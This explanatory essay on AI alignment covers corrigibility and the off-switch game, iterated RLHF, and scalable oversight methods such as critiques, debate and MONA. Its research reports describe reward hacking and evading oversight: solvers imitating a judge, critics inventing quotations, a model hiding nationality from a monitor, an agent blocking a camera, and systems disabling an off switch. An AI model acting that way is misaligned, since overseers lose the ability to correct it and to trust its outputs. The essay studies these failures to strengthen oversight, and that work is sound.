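People usually revise a proxy after it has done some harm. *Inverse reward design* tries to find the gaps earlier by treating the designers' proxy as evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) defines the task as inferring the true reward from the proxy, the setting the designers had in mind, and a set of rewards they might have meant. By Bayes' rule,

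P(G | M) ∝ P(M | G) × P(G).

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers are likely to choose M if optimising it gives good results in the training environment, as judged by G.

Suppose the service's engineers chose watch time while working with a catalogue of comedy and cooking videos. Watch time was a sensible choice for that catalogue whether all minutes are equally worthwhile or medical hoaxes harm people, so the engineers' choice isn't evidence for either possibility. When medical videos arrive, a system using this method will produce widely varying estimates of their value, so it will avoid them or ask. A system that takes M literally will promote them if people watch them.

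*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. It also describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain. Unlike an ordinary permission prompt, this procedure focuses on the questions the system would learn most from and uses each answer to change the objective.

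Designers can provide more evidence of their intended goal by writing a separate proxy for each of several environments, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The method then looks for a single goal that explains all the proxies. It treats the proxies as independent once the goal is known, which may not hold if the same engineer overlooks the same thing in each environment.

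The main weakness is the assumption that M worked well in training. If optimizing for watch time was already making the comedy viewers unhappy and nobody noticed, the system will infer that the designers wanted this result. The right goal also has to be in the set of possible rewards.

### Why a system might accept an off switch

A system with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from revising that objective or turning the system off, because it would usually achieve less of the objective if they did. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it doesn't resist these interventions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a definition from Soares and colleagues, in which such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention".

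An *assistance game* models a person and a system that both aim to maximise G, but only the person knows what G is, so the system has to learn about it from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very small game of this type. The system has a possible action whose value to the person, *U*, is unknown. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the person decide.

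Suppose the system gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the system asks, a person who knows the value allows the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 6. The advantage of asking over the best alternative is the smaller of two quantities:

- E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), the average benefit that the system would lose by switching itself off, here 6
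- E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0), the average harm that the person prevents, here 4

This advantage is never negative if the person is rational, and it is positive whenever the system considers both a good and a bad result possible, because the person's decision gives the system information. Such a system has a reason to treat the refusal of one hoax as evidence against others, whereas the watch-time ranking would just promote the next one.

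The advantage of asking shrinks as the system becomes more certain, so human mistakes can more easily outweigh it. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting at once if *e* is below 40 per cent. If the system is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, asking is better only if *e* is below 5 per cent.

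For a belief about *U* that follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of asking is

*σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| P(correction).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and *π*′ is the rate at which this probability rises with *U*. The first term is large if the system is uncertain and the person's decisions reflect the action's value. The second is the expected loss if the person's corrections had nothing to do with that value. One example in the paper is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

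Typical reviewers of AI agents make fewer mistakes than toddlers, but still enough to matter. In the earlier example based on the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the reviewer mistakenly refused about 185 legitimate requests for each harmful one stopped. Asking such a reviewer about every action is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about 185 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. That seems likely for deleting a live database, but not for most routine commands.

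Designers could make a system more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it always asks, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance between the system's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. The game also covers only one decision, and the system can learn about *U* only through the off switch. If it had another way to learn about *U*, it might do best to disable the switch, use that other way, and then decide for itself.

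### Mistaken people and wrong models

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a system that receives an order from a person at each of many decisions. The system uses the orders so far to estimate how much the person values various features of an action. It then either obeys the latest order or takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible system obeys every order only if the person never errs. If the person sometimes gives a bad order, a system with a correct model can do better by occasionally disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the system obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. An editor's veto would stop such a system only when the system's own estimate also favored stopping.

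Disobeying an order is fine if the system's model of the person is correct. In simulations, a system that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. In one example, three actions have two features each, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The system values an action by a weighted sum of its features, and no weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so it will never follow an order to take the middle one. Similarly, a video service's system that can represent more viewing only as always better or always worse would overrule an editor who asks for a moderate amount.

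*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes a similar objection about shutdown commands. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for assistance games.) Carey constructs cases in which programmers' errors in describing the possible rewards remove the system's reason to obey. In the off-switch example, this can happen if the description wrongly rules out the possibility that an action is harmful. The system then gains nothing by asking, and if it also allows for human error, asking appears worse than acting without asking.

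Milli and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. Designers should include too many features rather than too few, because irrelevant features made the simulated system more obedient, and it still outperformed one that obeyed blindly. A system can also check its model by obeying for a trial period. If it uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, it should agree with nearly every order when it considers each one separately. Frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing, and the system should then continue to obey. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and reduced performance only slightly otherwise. However, it can't detect a missing feature that makes no difference during the trial, such as the harm from hoaxes when the catalogue contains none.

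Carey would prefer a system that obeys shutdown commands even if its description of human preferences is wrong, as long as one small, verified part of it works, but finds difficulties with simple ways of building one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The system should neither block nor trigger the stop, and should work effectively the rest of the time. If this can be achieved, the stop will work even when the system is badly mistaken about G, but it is only a veto, so people must still correct the mistake.

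### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers of language models already revise their proxies by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model, standing in for people, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices, then optimised the language model against it. The large reward model also supplied the true score.

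Revision helped considerably. After the first round, strong optimisation (a KL divergence above about 200) drove the true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive under equally strong optimisation if the researchers restarted from the original language model each time. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. But the improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained whichever method they used. Even in later rounds, the distributions of proxy and true scores grew further apart as the model moved far from its starting point, and the average scores partly concealed this.

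The starting point of each round also mattered. One version that continued from the last optimised model instead of restarting overoptimised again in the second round. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although its reward model was trained on newer comparisons. A better objective therefore doesn't necessarily repair a system that has already adapted to a worse one. Developers can go back to an earlier copy of a language model, but a video service can't return its viewers and video makers to how they were before the ranking changed.

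The large reward model applied the same standard in every round, so these results apply to revision with a consistent judge. Wen's evaluators, by contrast, made more mistakes after a model had been trained to win approval. Nobody has yet shown that repeated human feedback would correct a proxy as reliably when the answers are hard to judge.

### Revisions that follow what is easy to measure

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that revising proxies may eventually suffer from the same problem as the proxies themselves. He expects people to cope for a while by recognising faults, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. But as the systems become more complex, he expects that people will no longer be able to reason their way to good revisions. They will have to find them by trial and error, which requires a result that is easy to measure.

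For example, the video service might test 100 new formulas for M and keep the one that leads to the fewest complaints. Some formulas will reduce complaints by making viewers happier, and others by harming mostly people who don't complain. Choosing the formula with the fewest complaints is the same kind of optimisation as before, applied to formulas instead of videos. Christiano gives a similar example from policing, where reported crime can fall because there is less crime or because people report less of it.

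There are already signs that revising an objective can replace one easily measured proxy with another. When YouTube stopped optimizing for views, it switched to watch time, which is just as easy to measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o more sycophantic, also revised the objective by adding a reward based on plentiful user ratings. Neither case shows that revision has to go this way, since watch time may still have been better than views and OpenAI reversed its change.

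Christiano's essay is a forecast without measurements. It doesn't say when human reasoning would stop being enough, and that point could differ widely between a recommendation system and a whole economy run by AI. His argument is strongest where the people who revise the objective are judged by the same metrics as the system. It is weaker where someone can judge a revision by evidence that wasn't used to choose it, such as careful interviews with a random sample of viewers, though the interviewers must still be able to tell whether the viewers are better off.

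## Can human review be strengthened enough to keep up?

People can correct a proxy only if they can tell good results from bad ones, and this gets harder as AI systems take on work their reviewers could not do. *Scalable oversight* means methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Most proposed methods use AI to help the reviewer.

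Such a helper adds little if it only repeats what the proxy measures. Developers must also train the helper, and if they reward it for convincing the reviewer, they create another proxy.

### Sandwiching: a test with known answers

Researchers cannot check whether a method helps people judge a piece of work if nobody can already judge it. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, suggested a way round this called *sandwiching*, which Bowman and colleagues developed further. Researchers pick a task that an AI model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group tries to match the experts with the model's help, and researchers compare the two groups' answers. For example, people without medical training could use a chatbot to look for medical hoaxes among new videos, and doctors could then mark their decisions.

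Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without it. They evidently used some of the assistant's correct information and rejected some of its mistakes.

Later results are less hopeful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple methods on people who knew the model was right most of the time but not always, and found no overall benefit. They also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work, whose participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

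Recchia and colleagues want researchers to check whether a method beats simply trusting the model, because doing better than that can be surprisingly hard. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer who always agrees with it is also right 90 per cent of the time, but one who catches six in ten of its mistakes and wrongly rejects one in ten of its correct answers is right only 87 per cent of the time. The second reviewer may still be worth having if the model's mistakes do much more harm than wrongful rejections.

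### Critiques: a model that looks for flaws

One way to help a reviewer is to train a second model, a critic, to point out flaws in the first model's work. Researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on this. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Their critics also helped but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone.

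False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 programs have a serious flaw, and a critic flags eight of them, along with 99 of the 990 sound programs. The reviewer gets 107 warnings, only eight of them correct. Checking 107 programs is far less work than checking 1,000, but a reviewer who has just seen a dozen false alarms may not look closely at the next warning.

A good critique gives the reviewer new information in a form that is easy to check, such as the line of code that fails and an input that makes it fail. But a critic built from the same model as the system it criticises may overlook the same flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, with AI models in every role, critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

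A critic doesn't always need to be better than the system it criticises. In experiments in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), stronger models gave better answers after reading critiques by weaker ones, though poor critiques reduced the benefit. This supports a common assumption in scalable oversight, that finding a flaw is easier than producing good work. However, the experiments had no human reviewers, and a model revising its own answer is doing a different task from a person deciding whether to accept it.

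### Debate: two helpers who disagree

A reviewer with one critic still has to decide whether to believe it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two equally capable AI systems to win debates against each other. The systems argue for different answers, taking turns for a fixed number of rounds, and then a less capable judge picks the winner.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to look at only one. Each debater gives separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half again. After ten splits they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge checks. The honest debater wins because a false total always has a false part, wherever the liar chooses to put it.

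The 2018 paper proves a much more general result, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of checking can settle any question in the class PSPACE. "Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes the judge decides the last small question correctly, as in the invoice example.

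In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether real judges do better with a debate. They used questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

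| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

Khan and colleagues then selected the AI systems' arguments for persuasiveness. AI judges became less accurate when they heard a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the selection helped debaters more when they defended the right answer. This is encouraging, since persuading the judge is the proxy that developers would train debaters on.

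The result depends on the marked quotations, which gave the judge evidence that neither debater could alter. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. An editor judging a debate about a ranking change would need similar evidence, such as viewers' answers to a survey.

### When the judge has the same information

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser that had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and even then it didn't clearly help the weakest judge. On the other tasks, the effect was small, absent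 or mixed.

The researchers also let the AI system choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A single adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debates, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic. They suspected that developers train models to answer questions more than to judge debates. They also noted that their experiments didn't use debate to train models, though such training is a major reason for studying debate.

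Debate may help people more than it helps AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and in groups whose members cast weighted votes it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A single adviser produced no improvement. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though this fall could be due to chance.

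The debates therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is a low standard for approving anything important, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carried over to related questions. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Debaters can also exploit the ways people think. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a study of whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges, and its title states the conclusion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the theoretical concern that a debate can establish the right fact while steering the judge's interpretation of it. For example, a debater can truthfully report either that 95 per cent of viewers had no complaint or that one in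 20 complained. An editor may react differently to the two statements, and an opponent can't refute either.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The invoice debate works because the honest debater can always find the half that contains the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes, who had been studying debate with human participants, described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which arises when an honest debater can't locate the error.

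Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a ranking change harms none of 1,000 groups of viewers. The honest debater knows from the total number of complaints that at least one group was harmed, but can't tell which. If the judge examines only one group, the honest debater has to guess and will probably pick an unharmed one. If the judge instead refuses to trust any argument with 1,000 parts, honest arguments of that length will lose too.

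In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution called *prover–estimator debate*. One debater divides a claim into parts, and the other states how probable each part is. The second debater can then doubt the whole argument without locating the error. For example, if an argument has 1,000 independent parts and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 37 per cent.

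They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses if the conclusion is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The example isn't stable, because if each claim were 99.99 per cent likely instead, the chance that all are true would be 90 per cent. The result therefore covers some long arguments, but not those whose conclusions depend on many small doubts.

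### Training with a critic in the room

The 2024 experiments used debate to help judges but did not train the debaters on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added this training. A model from Google DeepMind solved mathematics problems, and a weaker AI model judged its solutions. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the solver also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were favourable, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

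Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent, and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

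Developers without an answer key would probably value the stability more than the two extra points, because stability makes stopping at the right moment less important.

But the critic was also optimising a proxy. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver rebut the critic made the judge more reliable again.

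The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for doing so. In a separate test, they used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. It learned this only slowly, although it could learn to recognise wrong solutions. A helper may be able to recognise a wrong answer and still fail to convince the reviewer that it is wrong.

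Kenton and colleagues regard the results as encouraging for debate, but acknowledge that mathematics has checkable answers and that questions of value may be much harder to judge. The results were less favourable in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), where the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Neither experiment used human judges.

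### What happens as the gap grows?

A method that works today may fail once the AI system is much more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens by having AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop them. They measured general ability with Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in 11.

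With a gap of 400 points, they estimated these chances of successful oversight:

- *Debate* (judging which debater is right): 51.7 per cent
- *Mafia* (finding a secret enemy in a group): 13.5 per cent
- *Backdoor Code* (spotting hidden sabotage in a program): 10.0 per cent
- *Wargames* (stopping an AI system from escaping in a role-play): 9.4 per cent

The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, although it looks much better than the estimates for the other games. A judge who picks a side at random wins half of the time, while random play in the other games almost always fails.

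These figures already assume the best use of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each task easier, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each have a 70 per cent chance of success, both succeed only 49 per cent of the time.

The trends behind the estimates give more support to debate. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the saboteur much more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote sabotage that worked. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer most. Their games are simplified, they told the models to act as adversaries, and no people took part, so the percentages are not forecasts for human review.

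### Approval before outcomes

Critiques and debate are meant to help the reviewer recognise bad behaviour. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), instead changes the training so that the system has less reason to find plans the reviewer can't understand.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. A system can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step because it increases the reward from a later one. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this rating without seeing what the action leads to.

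Suppose the video service's system can propose to drop the survey that asks viewers how satisfied they are. Dropping it loses one point immediately but lets the system promote hoaxes unnoticed, which earns ten points later. Keeping it loses nothing and earns five points later. Ordinary training therefore favours dropping the survey, by nine points to five. Under MONA, an overseer who expects the survey to be useful might give two points for keeping it and none for dropping it. Keeping it then scores two points and dropping it scores minus one, even if the overseer never suspected the plan to promote hoaxes.

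Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three artificial environments. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, according to the researchers' separate tests.

In the second, a model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA,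 nationality had no effect on the decisions.

The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward, while with MONA it learned to push in one.

MONA gives the overseer no new information, and the system can still gain by making a single bad step look good. In the programming task, it could write code that just recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with other methods and keeping each step small enough for people to judge.

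The method also reduces performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move in the board game Go, made by the program AlphaGo, that experts at first took for a mistake. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually detect and correct, but they think it may become necessary when undetected failures could be catastrophic.

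### Forecasts that learn too much

The overseer's forecast has to stay independent of real outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints influenced the copy.

Better forecasters can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well each summary would do, traders might notice the hidden hints and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then reward the hints without understanding them. The safeguard is to judge whether the step makes sense, which is different from predicting the score accurately.

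In practice, overseers would probably need a model to supply most of these judgements. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this by replacing the exact approval ratings with learned ones. One model estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of the hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval rating.

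| Training | Hacked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that the original team released, so Heath confirmed them without repeating the training. The runs with learned approval lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million for the others, and Heath did most of them only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the hack, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the hack back.

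Learned approval also gives up an advantage of the original MONA method, which can work even when nobody has thought of the hack. One of Heath's models had to estimate how likely an action was to belong to the hack, so somebody had to know what the hack looked like. The learned ratings are also a new proxy, and a system may find actions that they overrate.

### The reviewer's time

These methods mostly aim to improve single judgements, but the number of judgements reviewers must make is also a problem. If an agent made 200 requests a day and each came with a debate of 900 words, the limit Khan and colleagues set, its reviewer would have 180,000 words to read, which would take about 12 hours at 250 words a minute.

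Reviewers could save debate for the most important decisions and hand the cases they are unsure of to someone with more time or access to the full text. Khan's human judges knew fairly well when they were likely to be right. They were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 94 per cent of those. On the rest they must have been right about 77 per cent of the time.

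AI judges could handle the volume, but Carro's results give little reason to expect debate to help them as it helps people. Kenton's results show that training can teach systems to exploit AI judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.
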